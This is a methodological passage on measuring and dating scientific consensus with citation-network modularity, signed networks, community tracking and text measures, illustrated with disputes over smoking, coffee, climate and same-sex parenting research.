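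Shwed and Bearman applied this to six propositions now accepted as facts, including that smoking and sunlight cause cancer, that coffee does not, and that human activity is changing the climate. They also examined two questions then in dispute, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. In the settled cases, the divisions within the network became less important as consensus formed.

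Shwed and Bearman distinguished three paths a literature can take, which they summarised in their 2012 reply to critics. Climate research followed a spiral path, in which scientists quickly answer one question and the answer raises new ones. On this path, modularity starts high, drops sharply and stays low, because papers on the new questions still cite a common core. The literature on sunlight and cancer has the same shape. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cyclical path, with scientists stuck on old questions. Research on vaccines and autism followed a flat path, in which scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside the field.

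A flat curve could mean that the criticism was irrelevant, or that researchers in the field keep answering a good objection badly. Only someone who knows the subject could tell which.

Shwed and Bearman also compared the curves with the dates of official statements. According to adams and Light, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and cancer appeared in 1964, before modularity had settled at a low level. IARC's 1997 report on ultraviolet radiation and the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) each came just after a sharp fall in modularity. The IPCC's 2007 report came well after the apparent consensus.

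This comparison is a weak test because a statement can come before, during or after the fall in modularity without counting against the method. Official reports may also speed up the consensus they describe. A stronger test would include literatures where specialists are known to have stayed divided for decades, such as the one on dietary salt, and check whether modularity remained high.

### Size and new fields

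The correction for size can itself produce a decline. Suppose a corpus grows from 100 papers to 10,000 and its modularity stays at 0.60. The natural logarithm of the number of papers rises from about 4.6 to about 9.2, so the scaled score halves from 0.13 to 0.065.

A correction like this makes sense if larger networks tend to have higher modularity, but they don't always. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) found weak to moderate negative correlations between modularity and size in superstring theory, higher-order network science and graph representation learning. Dividing by the logarithm would have exaggerated the declines in those fields. Modularity did not always fall as the networks grew, however. In graph representation learning, it rose after the 2019–2021 window while the network more than doubled.

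*The backbone of science* (2026) found a different pattern using a variant of modularity that measures how well communities survive random disturbance. In complete citation networks, this measure generally rose over time, as did the average number of citations per paper. But in a thinned-out network for an AI-related field, it peaked around 2008 and then declined, which the study attributes to massive attention and a sudden increase in papers. A single correction is therefore unlikely to suit every literature. Researchers should plot raw modularity and the number of papers next to the scaled score, and be suspicious of a decline that appears only after scaling.

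A real fall in modularity may not mean that a dispute has ended, either. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* interprets it as the emergence of a research area, as previously separate groups of researchers begin to combine their knowledge. Its networks link two works when a later paper cites both, but the same ambiguity applies to networks of direct citations. Toxicologists and epidemiologists who start working together on coffee would lower modularity even if they had never disagreed.

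### Cigarettes in the 1970s

In the smoking literature, modularity unexpectedly indicated high contestation in the 1970s, years after the Surgeon General's report. According to the grant record on Grantome, this was due to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette, and the project included in-depth interviews with them.

Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, returned to this period and combined network measures with an analysis of how each camp wrote its scientific texts in each period. Historians had concentrated on two disputes in which the tobacco industry tried to obstruct the science, one about smoking and cancer in the 1950s and 1960s and one about passive smoking in the 1980s and 1990s. Shwed found that in the years between, scientists worked with the industry on a less hazardous cigarette, and that this work led researchers towards discovering the dangers of passive smoking.

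This is an interesting historical result, and the network measure drew attention to a neglected decade. But the result also makes the word "contestation" look doubtful. Someone trying to make cigarettes less harmful presumably accepts that ordinary cigarettes are harmful, so at least part of the division may have been between research programmes with different aims rather than between people who disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer. Shwed had to read the texts to find out what the groups were doing.

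### The objection about critical citations

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, argued that the method could not distinguish consensus from contention because it treated every citation as positive. They objected that a few critical links can change the communities a program finds, that the communities are probably specialties, and that a lack of citations between groups does not show that they disagree.

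Traag's *Algorithms and Dynamical Models for Communities and Reputation in Social Networks* describes the tests in detail. The first used Shwed and Bearman's data on sunlight and cancer, and a new corpus on smoking and cancer collected the same way. Finding the real critical citations would have meant reading thousands of papers, so the team instead made a random 5% or 10% of the links negative. They then ran the community detection again, compared the new groups with the original ones, and repeated the whole procedure a hundred times for each year.

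They compared the divisions using normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two divisions are identical and 0 when a paper's group in one division gives no information about its group in the other. Because the program can give different groups each time, they also ran it repeatedly without changing any links. Even 5% of negative links changed the groups more than rerunning the program did.

The test shows that the groups are sensitive to negative links, but random links are a poor substitute for real criticism. In the earlier example, 12 of the 13 links fall inside a group, so a randomly chosen link is almost certain to be internal, and making it negative pulls that group apart. A real attack on the other group would leave both groups intact. Traag expects real criticism to have a larger effect because it tends to run between specific communities. This seems right if opponents cite each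 other so often that an unsigned analysis puts them in one community. If they already form two communities, real criticism could easily have a smaller effect than the random links.

The proportions were also fairly high. Even 5% is about twice the share of negative citations that Catalini and colleagues found in immunology, though it is close to Xia and colleagues' broader measure in neuroscience. 10% of all links would be high for an ordinary scientific literature, though perhaps not for one in a fierce dispute.

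### Specialties or sides

The second test asked what the communities in the smoking corpus had in common. The team looked for words that were frequent in the abstracts of one community and rare elsewhere, using a standard score called tf-idf:

tf-idf = (uses of the word / uses of the document's most common word) × log(N/n)

N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose "radon" appears five times in an abstract whose most common word appears ten times, and 100 of 10,000 abstracts mention radon. With natural logarithms, the score for "radon" is 0.5 × 4.6, or 2.3. If "cancer" also appears five times in that abstract but 9,000 abstracts contain it, its score is only about 0.05.

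Between 1977 and 2000, the twelve largest communities had distinct topics. One had high scores for "breast", "prostate" and "women", another for "lung", "radon" and "worker". Others focused on cervical cancer, mutations in the gene p53, or two cancer-causing chemicals from tobacco. Traag calls these thematic communities, whose members study the same subject, as opposed to positional communities, whose members share a view and reject the other group's.

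This is good evidence that the communities were mostly specialties, but it doesn't show that they were free of disputes. Researchers who disagree about radon use the same vocabulary, so they could argue without affecting the words that distinguish the radon community from the breast cancer community. Traag accepts that the thematic groups might divide further into opposed camps if the negative citations were known.

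The third objection, that failing to cite a paper doesn't imply disagreeing with it, is generally correct, but opponents do sometimes cite each other less. In the salt literature, for example, reports were more likely to cite those that had reached the same conclusion. A lack of citations between two groups of papers can therefore be a sign of a dispute, but someone has to check the papers' stances to establish that the dispute exists.

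### The reply

In their reply, Shwed and Bearman argued that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the procedure. They also called the proposed remedy, marking citations as positive or negative, self-defeating because it requires the expert evaluation they had set out to avoid and so rules out an unbiased result.

The first point has some merit. The procedure uses the overall strength of the divisions, not which papers are in which community. The random-link test measured changes in membership, so it doesn't directly show that critical citations would have changed the trend in modularity. But the two-group example shows that they can, since eight attacks lower the unsigned score as much as eight endorsements do.

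The second point is weaker. A coder can often judge whether an author criticises a paper without deciding who is right, though coders do disagree about these judgements. The unsigned method also depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the proposition and the search terms, and read papers to learn what the consensus is. When adams and Light applied the method to research on the children of same-sex parents, they read highly cited articles for this purpose. Leaving out the signs removes one source of bias, but the measure can then fail to distinguish argument from agreement.

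### What signs add in a public debate

The critics tested their remedy on Dutch newspapers, where criticism is easier to find. The data covered the debate about integrating minorities, from the murder of the politician Pim Fortuyn in May 2002 to that of the film-maker Theo van Gogh in November 2004. Uitermark had read 149 long articles and coded 1,779 references to people and organisations as positive (318), neutral (930) or negative (531). The critics left out the neutral references and weighted each link by the number of positive references minus the number of negative ones. They used the largest connected part of the network, which contained 323 people and organisations.

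When the team treated all the links as positive, the program found several fairly dense groups that did not match the sides of the debate. When the links kept their positive or negative signs, it found two large communities. One consisted mostly of people who argued against stigmatising Islam and minorities. Most people in the other saw mass migration and radical Islam as a threat to the Netherlands and Western civilisation. Many links joined the two communities, and most were negative. The similarity between the signed and unsigned divisions was only 0.34.

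The debate shows that opponents don't necessarily ignore each other. But 30% of the coded references were negative, more than ten times the share in immunology, so distinguishing positive from negative references will probably make less difference in most scientific literatures.

*Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) is the clearest test so far of what signs add, though it too concerns a Dutch public debate rather than science. It uses more than 400,000 tweets from December 2017 to May 2019 about Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), a character in the Dutch Sinterklaas celebrations whom white people play in blackface. Opponents consider the character racist, and supporters defend it as a tradition.

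The team classified users' positions from the text of their tweets, without using the network, and then compared three networks of the same debate. In the retweet network, only 3.5% of links joined users on opposite sides. In the mention network, where a link meant that one user had named another, 64.5% did. Whether the two sides appear isolated or in constant conversation therefore depends on which kind of link is counted.

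The third network combined retweets and mentions and marked each link as positive or negative. The two sides interacted, but 81.6% of the links between them were negative, while 96.6% of the links within a side were positive.

The team also used a program to find the communities. In the mention network, it put 99.6% of users in a single community. In the retweet network, it found two, one made up of 94% supporters of Zwarte Piet and the other of 95% opponents. The signed network split into almost the same two groups as the retweet network, and 85% of the links between them were negative.

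The retweets revealed the camps without the help of signs, because retweets are nearly always endorsements. The signs showed how the camps treated each other. Scientific papers have no equivalent of the retweet. A citation is more like a mention, though usually friendlier, so a citation network may mix endorsement and attack and hide the camps.

Because the links had a direction as well as a sign, the team could compare how often each side criticised other users, which neither unsigned network would have allowed. A third of supporters had criticised at least one user, compared with 18% of opponents. Supporters had on average three times as many negative outgoing links as opponents, and a small, very active group accounted for much of the difference.

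The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Four Dutch speakers helped label 6,056 mentions by hand as positive, negative or unclear. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was only 0.42. A classifier trained on these labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67. The team left out links it could not classify, about a third of the mention network, so the 81.6% applies only to links classified as positive or negative.

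The method may also have inflated the contrast. Keuchenius and colleagues gave the classifier each user's predicted position in the debate as well as the text. The classifier can therefore learn to associate mentions between opponents with hostility, and may label an ambiguous mention as negative partly because the users are on opposite sides. The method also counted retweets as positive automatically, which raises the share of positive links within each side. Anyone who adapts it to citations should hide the papers' stances from the classifier. Otherwise the method itself will partly produce the finding that opposed papers criticise each other.

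### When the communities themselves change

Modularity can also change for reasons that have little to do with disagreement or collaboration. For example, *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, the study of two HIV/AIDS journals, built networks by linking papers that shared references. Modularity generally rose in both journals, apart from a sharp drop around the time they began to label articles as basic science, clinical science, or social and epidemiological science.

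That drop came mainly from a fall in the number of communities, and the remaining ones were still about as separate, so it doesn't show that a dispute ended. If communities are equal in size, modularity is the share of links inside communities minus 1/k, where k is the number of communities. If 70% of links are inside communities in both cases, modularity is 0.59 with nine communities and 0.53 with six.

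It isn't clear that the labels caused the drop. The calculation didn't use them, so they could have affected it only by changing what the journals published or what authors cited. The study gives both 1998 and 1999 as the year they appeared, and each point on the curve covers four years of papers, so a new policy should have taken time to show its full effect. This is a good reason to plot the number of communities and the share of links inside them alongside modularity, and to check for changes in editorial policy before interpreting a sudden rise or fall.

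Network size can also determine which communities a program finds. Traag describes a resolution limit, which prevents modularity from detecting small communities in large networks. Suppose twenty of the four-paper groups from the earlier example are arranged in a ring, with a single link between each group and the next. Keeping all twenty apart gives a modularity of 0.81, while merging them into ten pairs gives 0.83. A program that maximises modularity would therefore merge groups that were clearly separate on their own.

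This matters for disputes because the camps are often small compared with the corpus. If the corpus covers everything on coffee and health, both sides of the pancreas dispute might end up in one community on cancer. Researchers can narrow the corpus or use a method with an adjustable level of detail. Keuchenius and colleagues used an adjustable method, with a setting that favours large communities. A finer setting might have split the mention network, but probably not into the two sides, since most of its links joined opponents.

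High modularity can also arise by chance, because a program that searches many possible divisions will often find one that scores high even in a random network. One check is to shuffle the links, keeping the number for each paper the same, and see whether the real network scores clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

Modularity seems to be more stable than the assignment of individual papers to groups. Two algorithms gave similar results in adams and Light's study of same-sex parenting, and also in *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*. That supports the general shape of a modularity curve, but it doesn't make any particular paper's assignment reliable. Before calling a group of papers a camp, researchers should run the algorithm many times and keep only the papers that nearly always end up together.

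### Choosing a signed or an unsigned network

An unsigned network is enough to map the specialties in a literature or to see whether groups have begun to cite each other. It can also help find camps if the researchers already know each paper's stance. Suppose a search on coffee finds two communities of 50 papers each. If 40 papers in the first report harm and 42 in the second report none, the communities roughly match the sides of the dispute. If each has 25 papers of each kind, they are probably specialties that both contain the dispute.

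Researchers need a signed network to study who attacks whom or whether hostility is growing. They also need one to show that a fall in modularity reflects consensus, although in that case it may be enough to read a sample of the new links between the communities and check whether they are friendly.

The main practical difficulty is that critical citations are rare. Suppose 60 of a network's 2,000 links are critical. A classifier with 70% precision and 60% recall will flag about 51 links, of which 36 are critical and 15 are false alarms. Even a few false alarms could wrongly split a small community into opposed camps. Reading the 51 flagged passages would take an afternoon and remove the false alarms, but the 24 missed criticisms would still count as support or neutral mentions. If most of those came from one camp, the other will wrongly appear to be the more critical of the two.

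Researchers also need a rule for combining several citing sentences into one link. If they subtract the negative sentences from the positive ones, as in the newspaper study, one compliment and one attack cancel out. Under a majority rule, which Keuchenius and colleagues used, three sentences praising a paper's method would outweigh one criticising its conclusion, and the link would count as support. If the dispute is about the conclusion, it is better to mark only the sentences that discuss it as positive or negative. Sentences that merely report a controversy should be marked as neither.

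Papers usually cite only older papers, so a network of papers shows each attack but not an exchange between two people. Combining each author's papers into one point, as the newspaper study did, makes replies visible. It also hides changes of mind, since an author who attacked a claim in 1985 and accepted it in 1995 becomes one point with links of both kinds. Building a separate author network for each citation window avoids most of this problem but leaves fewer critical links in each network.

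## Following literatures as they split, merge and die

Community-detection programs divide each citation window from scratch, so their output doesn't connect a group in one window with a group in the next. Before researchers can say that a camp has grown, split or disappeared, they have to decide which later group, if any, is the same camp.

### Matching groups by their members

The usual method is to calculate the overlap between an earlier group A and a later group B. This is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have between them:

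overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical groups and 0 for groups with nobody in common. Suppose 100 authors form a community on coffee and cancer in the early 1990s. In the late 1990s the program finds a community of 70 authors, 60 of them from the old group, and another of 40 authors, 30 of them from the old group. The overlaps are 60/110, or 0.55, and 30/110, or 0.27. What happened to the original community depends on how much overlap the researchers require for a match:

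| Minimum overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | The community split in two |
| 0.50 | It shrank to 70 authors, and a new community of 40 appeared |
| 0.60 | It died, and two new communities appeared |

Mergers have the same problem. Suppose communities of 80 and 30 authors are followed by one community of 100, with 70 authors from the first, 25 from the second and five newcomers. The overlaps are 70/110 (0.64) and 25/105 (0.24). With a minimum of 0.50, the larger community counts as having grown and the smaller one as having died, although 25 of its 30 authors are in the new community. Even if all 30 had joined, the overlap would have been only 0.30, because the measure is lower when the communities differ in size.

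One remedy is to calculate both the share of the small group that moved into the new one (here 83%) and the share of the new group that came from the small one (25%). Oliveira and Figueira (2026), in *BERTilda*, use shares like these to track topics in collections of text, but their default minimum is 30% for each share, so the small group would still count as having disappeared. It is safer to report the events found at several thresholds and rely mainly on those that appear at all of them.

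### Groups that outlast their members

Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, distinguished six events in the life of a community: birth, death, growth, contraction, merging and splitting. They followed groups of co-authors among more than 30,000 physicists over 142 months, and groups of callers among more than 4 million mobile phone customers over a year.

To match groups between two time steps, they combined the links from both into one network and found its communities as well. With their algorithm, every community from either step lies wholly inside one community of the combined network, so only groups inside the same combined community can match. When there were several candidates, they paired the groups with the highest overlap first.

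Small groups lasted longest when their membership hardly changed. One group of co-authors, built around three people, survived for 52 months. Large groups lasted longest when they kept replacing their members, and one large group with a stable membership broke up after four months.

A camp in a long dispute may continue after all its founders have left. Suppose a camp of 100 authors replaces its 25 longest-standing members in every time window. Consecutive windows always share 75 of their 125 distinct authors, an overlap of 0.60, but after four replacements none of the original members remain. Researchers who compared only the first and last windows would conclude that the camp had died. They should match each window to the next and follow the chain of matches.

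### What to match when every paper is new

Authors can appear in many time windows, but a paper has only one publication date. If the windows don't overlap, they share no papers, so matching communities by their papers would count every community as dead at the end of its window.

One solution is to use overlapping windows. If each window covers four years and starts one year after the last, two consecutive windows together cover five years and share three of them. A perfectly stable community that publishes the same number of papers every year will then have an overlap of 0.60, so a threshold of 0.70 would miss it.

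Another is to use the references. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, describe the two standard ways of doing this:

- Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same work.
- Co-citation links two works that the same paper cites.

Suppose papers X and Y both cite MacMahon and Yen's coffee study and a study of smokers, while paper Z cites the study of smokers and a study of rats. X and Y are coupled through two shared references, and each is coupled to Z through one. The coffee study and the study of smokers are co-cited twice. The coupling between X and Y is fixed once both are in print, but the co-citation count can rise as later papers cite both studies.

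Researchers can match co-citation groups from one window to the next by calculating how much their cited works overlap, because authors keep citing many of the same works. Coupling groups consist of new papers in each window, but researchers can compare the works that each group cites most. With either method, a camp that replaces its old evidence with better studies may seem to have died even if it still defends the same claim.

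A third way to follow literatures is through their vocabulary. In *Exploring, browsing and interacting with multi-scale structures of knowledge*, Lobbé, Delanoë and Chavalarias (2021) group terms that occur together in each period and match the groups across periods by their overlap. At a threshold of zero, everything belongs to one branch. As the threshold rises, the weakest links break and the branch divides. The researcher chooses a setting that determines whether the result is a few large branches or many small ones, and Lobbé and colleagues accept that this makes the map partly a product of the researcher's perception.

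Aria and colleagues group the papers once, using the whole collection, so they don't have to match groups across periods. They then measure how close the groups are in references and in topics in each period. Using the same groups throughout makes the periods comparable, but a group that splits still counts as one group.

Grouping several decades of papers together can also produce eras instead of camps, since papers mostly cite what was current when they were written. In *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks*, Leicht, Clarkson and colleagues (2007) sorted US Supreme Court opinions into two groups by the years in which later opinions cited them. One group contained nearly all the cases from before the court's constitutional crisis of 1937, and the other nearly all the cases from after it. Their method was designed to find patterns in time, so it was likely to find any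 eras that existed, but plotting the publication dates of supposed camps is still a useful check. If one camp consists of coffee studies from before 1990 and the other of studies from after 1990, they may be the same field before and after researchers began adjusting for smoking.

### Separating real changes from noise

Community detection is unstable, so a small change in the data can make a literature appear to split or merge when it did not. Martin Rosvall and Carl Bergstrom dealt with this by resampling in *Mapping change in large networks* (2010), a study of citations among about 7,000 journals over a decade. Journals are easy to match from year to year because they persist.

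They replaced each citation count with a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution whose mean was the real count. If one journal cited another 100 times, the new number would usually be between 80 and 120. They detected communities again in each resampled network and looked for sets of journals that stayed together in at least 95% of these networks. A community held together by a few stray citations would often break apart and fail this test.

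Alluvial diagrams, which look like streams dividing and joining, show the results. Each column is a year, each block in it is a community of journals, and the bands between columns show where the journals went. Neuroscience changed from an interdisciplinary specialty into a discipline of its own. Resampling makes it less likely that this change was due to chance variation in the citation counts, but it can't explain why the journals came together. Neuroscientists could have formed their own field without disagreeing with molecular biologists.

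Morini, Flandrin and colleagues (2017), in *Revealing evolutions in dynamical networks*, studied 6,500 papers by 83 researchers who were important in the early development of wavelets, a mathematical tool for analysing signals and images. They linked papers that shared at least two references. They used four-year windows that moved forward one year at a time, and removed noise using neighbouring windows.

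In the window for 1994, the program merged a group of mathematicians with a group of engineers. But two separate groups in the window before matched two in the window after, so the team treated the merger as an error and split the 1994 community, assigning each paper to the stream in which it appeared in the neighbouring windows. Corrections like this affected 24 communities, containing about 10% of the articles, and hardly changed the modularity of the networks. The method can't correct the latest window this way, because there is no later window to compare it with.

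In the corrected history, the researchers worked in largely unrelated fields before about 1985. They came together around 1990, when wavelets were a new subject that interested them all, then moved apart as wavelets became an established tool for astronomical images, image compression and other purposes. This separation looks like specialisation, since they were applying a method they all accepted to different problems.

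### Splits and agreement in the wording

Citations take time to accumulate, and some databases lack them, so researchers also look for splits in the text. Oliveira and Figueira convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They find the topics in each time window separately, then assign every document to the most similar topic in the window before and the window after. The program records a split if most of a topic's documents are assigned to two or more later topics, and at least half the documents in each of those are assigned to the earlier topic.

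They tested this on 357,896 tweets by members of the US Congress. Three people judged 30 examples of each type of event, and at least two of them confirmed 87% of the continuations, 80% of the disappearances, 77% of the splits and 67% of the mergers. With only 30 examples, the true figure for mergers could be from about 49% to 81%. The test didn't measure how many events the program missed, and scientific abstracts might give different results.

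Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026) applied embeddings to scientific papers in *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*. In each of five historical cases, including special relativity and deep learning, they assigned papers to ten concepts chosen in advance. They then removed one concept's papers and measured how much the spread of the concepts changed. If an idea reorganised its field, removing its papers should change the spread much more after the idea emerged than before.

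The tested idea ranked first among the ten concepts in four cases. The exception was the attention mechanism used in modern language models, which ranked fourth. This is encouraging, but the team knew which ideas should rank first, and it chose ten concepts after also trying five and eight. The method measures how much an idea rearranged a field, which could happen with or without disagreement.

A simpler approach is to measure how concentrated a field's vocabulary is. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, define a consensus score as follows:

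consensus = 1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ p log p

V is the number of different words, p is each word's share of the text, and H is the entropy, which is highest when all the words are equally common. If a field uses four words equally often, its score is 0. If one word makes up 70% of the text and the other three make up 10% each, the score is 0.32.

In 167,959 titles and abstracts from eight disciplines, the natural sciences generally scored higher than the social sciences, as Evans and colleagues expected. Part of this difference may come from sample size. The last physics sample had 983,417 words and the last sociology sample 58,416. In larger samples, rare words accumulate and raise log V faster than H, which tends to raise the score. The team got similar results when they selected the articles in other ways, but samples of equal length would be a better check.

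The more basic problem is that opponents often use the same vocabulary, so a literature full of argument about one question could score higher than one with little disagreement that covers many subjects.

Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, compared the structure of a field's concepts with explicit signs of agreement. They used 2.6 million abstracts to build a network for each field, linking noun phrases that appeared in the same abstract. They counted each network's cores, which are sets of central concepts with dense links to one another. They also counted occurrences of 42 words associated with consensus, such as "agree" and "compatible", in 3,226 physics abstracts that commented on earlier work. These abstracts contained more of the words when their fields had fewer cores.

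The association is modest, with a coefficient just over twice its standard error. Some of the words can also describe agreement between a simulation and an experiment, not just agreement among scientists. The number of cores grew by at least 77% in all three branches of physics and fell by about half in psychology and related fields. This probably doesn't mean that disagreement rose in physics and fell in psychology. The new cores in physics were small and could easily be new specialties.

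A count of cores could be a misleading measure of disagreement. Kedrick and colleagues' map of women's studies in 2010 has two large cores, one for humanistic approaches and one for biomedical approaches, but a literary scholar and a medical researcher would use different concepts even if they agreed about everything.

### When a literature dies

A matching procedure counts a community as dead when no later group resembles it closely enough, but many of these deaths may be false. When Oliveira and Figueira matched topics by their words alone, without embeddings or the movement of documents, the program labelled 106 of the 120 test cases as disappearances, and the judges confirmed only 23% of these. However, the team used the same thresholds for both kinds of similarity. Scores based on words are probably lower, so a lower threshold might have prevented some of the errors.

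Even a real decline is hard to date. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* reports that six classic machine-learning topics became less common in abstracts at top conferences before they declined in other texts. Someone who studied only those conferences would date the decline too early for the wider literature.

Research fields also normally decline. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) used 1.5 million preprints and found the same general pattern in 175 fields, with the number of papers rising quickly and then falling more slowly. A shrinking literature on a disputed question may therefore mean only that researchers have turned to other topics. Treating the decline as a sign of agreement is a common cause of mistakes in dating a settlement.

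### Quarrel or specialisation

Specialisation is so common that it should usually be the first explanation considered when a citation network splits, though such splits are often taken as a sign of disagreement. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) found that most journals became more specialised over several decades, although bioscience journals became more interdisciplinary. In theory, too, fields can split without disagreement. The survey *Data-driven Computational Social Science* (2020) describes a model in which disciplines emerge as groups of collaborators split and merge, mainly because of social interactions.

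Comparing what groups cite with what they write about can help narrow down why a literature has split. If two groups cite the same works but write about different subjects, they have probably specialised. If they write about the same subject but cite different works, they may be rivals. In the salt dispute, for example, the two sides' systematic reviews drew on different studies.

Aria and colleagues compared the references and topics of 2,004 management papers that used citation analysis. They sorted the papers by their references into 16 groups, which make 120 pairs. Of these pairs, 26 were closer than expected by chance in both references and topics, 20 in topics only, 9 in references only and 65 in neither.

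Sharing a subject doesn't make two groups opponents, so the 20 pairs that were close only in topics may not be rivals. For example, one group drew on the economics of public science and another on the literature about forecasting technology, and both wrote about patents. Opponents can also cite the same works and disagree about what they show, so two groups that are close in both topics and citations may still be in dispute.

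The groups depend on the settings. When Aria and colleagues linked each paper to its 5 nearest neighbours instead of 10, they got 35 reference-based groups instead of 16. Topics based on keywords also had little in common with topics based on titles and abstracts. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.12.

Other evidence is more direct, though some of it requires reading the papers:

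| Evidence | Suggests a quarrel | Suggests specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | The groups give opposite answers to the same question | They agree, or address different questions |
| Citations between groups | Many dispute the other group's findings | Most use its findings or methods |
| What they study | The same populations and outcomes | Different populations, organs or methods |
| Review articles | Each side omits or rejects the other's relevant studies | Each covers its own subject |
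| Authors | Few write with members of the other group | Some publish in both groups |

Suppose the coffee community from the beginning of this section really did split into groups of 70 and 40 authors. If 85% of the first group's papers say coffee causes pancreatic cancer, 80% of the second group's deny it, and 30 of the 100 citations between the groups are critical, the split almost certainly came from disagreement. If one group studies the pancreas and the other the bladder, and only 3 of the 100 citations are critical, specialisation is a much more likely cause.

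A dispute can also end in specialisation. Two camps may argue for ten years, tire of it and stop citing each other, and they may even move to different subjects. The windows after the split would then contain few critical citations. Researchers should therefore check how authors in the two groups cited one another in the last windows before the split. If criticism between the future groups was rising, the later lack of criticism is poor evidence that they had ever agreed.

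## Dating the settlement of a dispute

A dispute rarely ends in a particular year, so researchers who want a date need a rule for choosing one. The rule must specify an indicator, such as modularity, the disagreement rate or the share of papers on one side, as well as a threshold the indicator must cross and how long it must stay past it. Researchers should write the rule down before they look at the data, because these choices can move the date by a decade. Someone who already knows when a court ruled or an agency reported could easily, even without meaning to, pick a rule that matches that date.

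### One series, several dates

Suppose researchers calculate modularity for the literature on coffee and pancreatic cancer in five-year windows, each starting two years after the last:

| Papers from | Modularity | Below 0.40? | Below half the peak (0.31)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1987 | 0.62 | No | No |
| 1985–1989 | 0.55 | No | No |
| 1987–1991 | 0.47 | No | No |
| 1989–1993 | 0.41 | No | No |
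| 1991–1995 | 0.38 | Yes | No |
| 1993–1997 | 0.42 | No | No |
| 1995–1999 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| 1997–2001 | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| 1999–2003 | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| 2001–2005 | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
| 2003–2007 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 2005–2009 | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |

One team considers the dispute settled when modularity stays below 0.40 for three windows in a row, and dates the settlement to the window ending in 1999. Another team requires three windows below half the peak modularity, and dates it to 2005. Both rules are reasonable. If the first team had not required three windows, it would have chosen 1995, just before modularity rose again.

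Each of these dates refers to a five-year window. The window ending in 1999 contains papers from 1995 onwards, and the change could have happened at any point in those years. A wide window also spreads a sudden change over time. Suppose the two camps settled their dispute at the start of 1996, and modularity for a single year's papers dropped at once from 0.60 to 0.20. If the value for a window is roughly the average of its years, the values for the windows ending in 1996 to 2000 will be 0.52, 0.44, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.40 then dates the settlement to 1998, and a threshold of 0.25 dates it to 2000. It is more accurate to report "between 1994 and 1998", the years covered by the first window below 0.40.

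Overlapping windows also make a low level of disagreement look more persistent than it is. The three windows the first team relied on all contain the papers from 1999. The first window in the table that shares no papers with 1995–1999 is 2001–2005, so the team needs data up to 2005 to check its date independently.

### Same-sex parenting and the Supreme Court

In 2013 the US Supreme Court considered two cases on same-sex marriage in which the welfare of children was an issue. Justice Antonin Scalia said during oral argument that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harms a child. The American Sociological Association told the Court there was a clear consensus that these children fared just as well as others. Whether sociologists agreed mattered legally because the Court's criteria for scientific testimony, from a 1993 case, include widespread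 acceptance in the relevant scientific community.

adams and Light used Shwed and Bearman's method to find out who was right about the consensus. Their search of Web of Science on 2 March 2013 returned 21,369 publications. They chose that cutoff because they wanted to know what anyone could reasonably have claimed while the cases were before the Court. After removing papers with no citation links and those from before 1966, they had 19,430.

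Modularity was high in windows ending before the mid-1980s, fell sharply from then until the mid-1990s, and then stayed low. adams and Light set no numerical threshold for consensus, which they place "sometime after the mid-1990s" in one passage and early in the twenty-first century in another. They also describe 1993 as just after the sharp decline, but 1996 as part of it. These are all fair descriptions of a curve that falls and gradually levels off, but they don't give a single date that a court could use.

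Since the search had returned some irrelevant papers, such as twin studies, they repeated the analysis on smaller networks. They started from a core set of works cited in three briefs to the Court and in a consensus statement in the journal *Pediatrics*. They followed the references outwards by one, two and three steps, which gave networks of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 publications. Modularity fell in all three, but it fell later in networks closer to the core set. From the late 1990s, the curves were almost identical.

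The later dates may be more accurate, because the smaller networks contain less irrelevant material. But part of the delay could come from dividing modularity by the logarithm of the number of papers. Suppose two networks followed the invented series above, one with 300 papers in each window and the other with 10,000. A scaled threshold of 0.055 corresponds to a modularity of 0.31 in the small network and 0.51 in the large one. The large network would cross it in the window ending in 1991 and the small one in the window ending in 2005. Adams and Light compared the shapes of the curves, not the dates when they crossed a threshold, so scaling probably explains only some of the difference.

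The core set has another weakness. All four documents argued that there was a consensus, and Adams and Light discuss an opposing brief but did not add its references. The smaller networks are therefore good for checking the influence of irrelevant papers but poor for detecting neglected dissent.

### Finding out what the consensus was

A fall in modularity doesn't reveal what a field has agreed on. To find out, adams and Light read the most cited 10% of papers in four windows:

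- In the window ending in 1985, results were mixed and mostly came from interviews with small samples. Where studies found differences, children of same-sex parents were more likely to have been through a parental divorce.
- By 1990, researchers were comparing single parents with one another, to separate the effect of a parent's sexuality from that of a broken home. These studies began to find no differences.
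- In the windows ending in 2000 and 2010, the overwhelming view was that there were no differences. The few exceptions favoured the children of same-sex parents, for example by finding closer bonds with their parents.

In every period the papers concentrated on lesbian mothers and on the children's own sexual orientation, so the consensus was better supported for lesbian mothers' children and that outcome than for same-sex parents in general. Reading only the most cited papers can also miss dissent, because researchers might not cite results they disliked.

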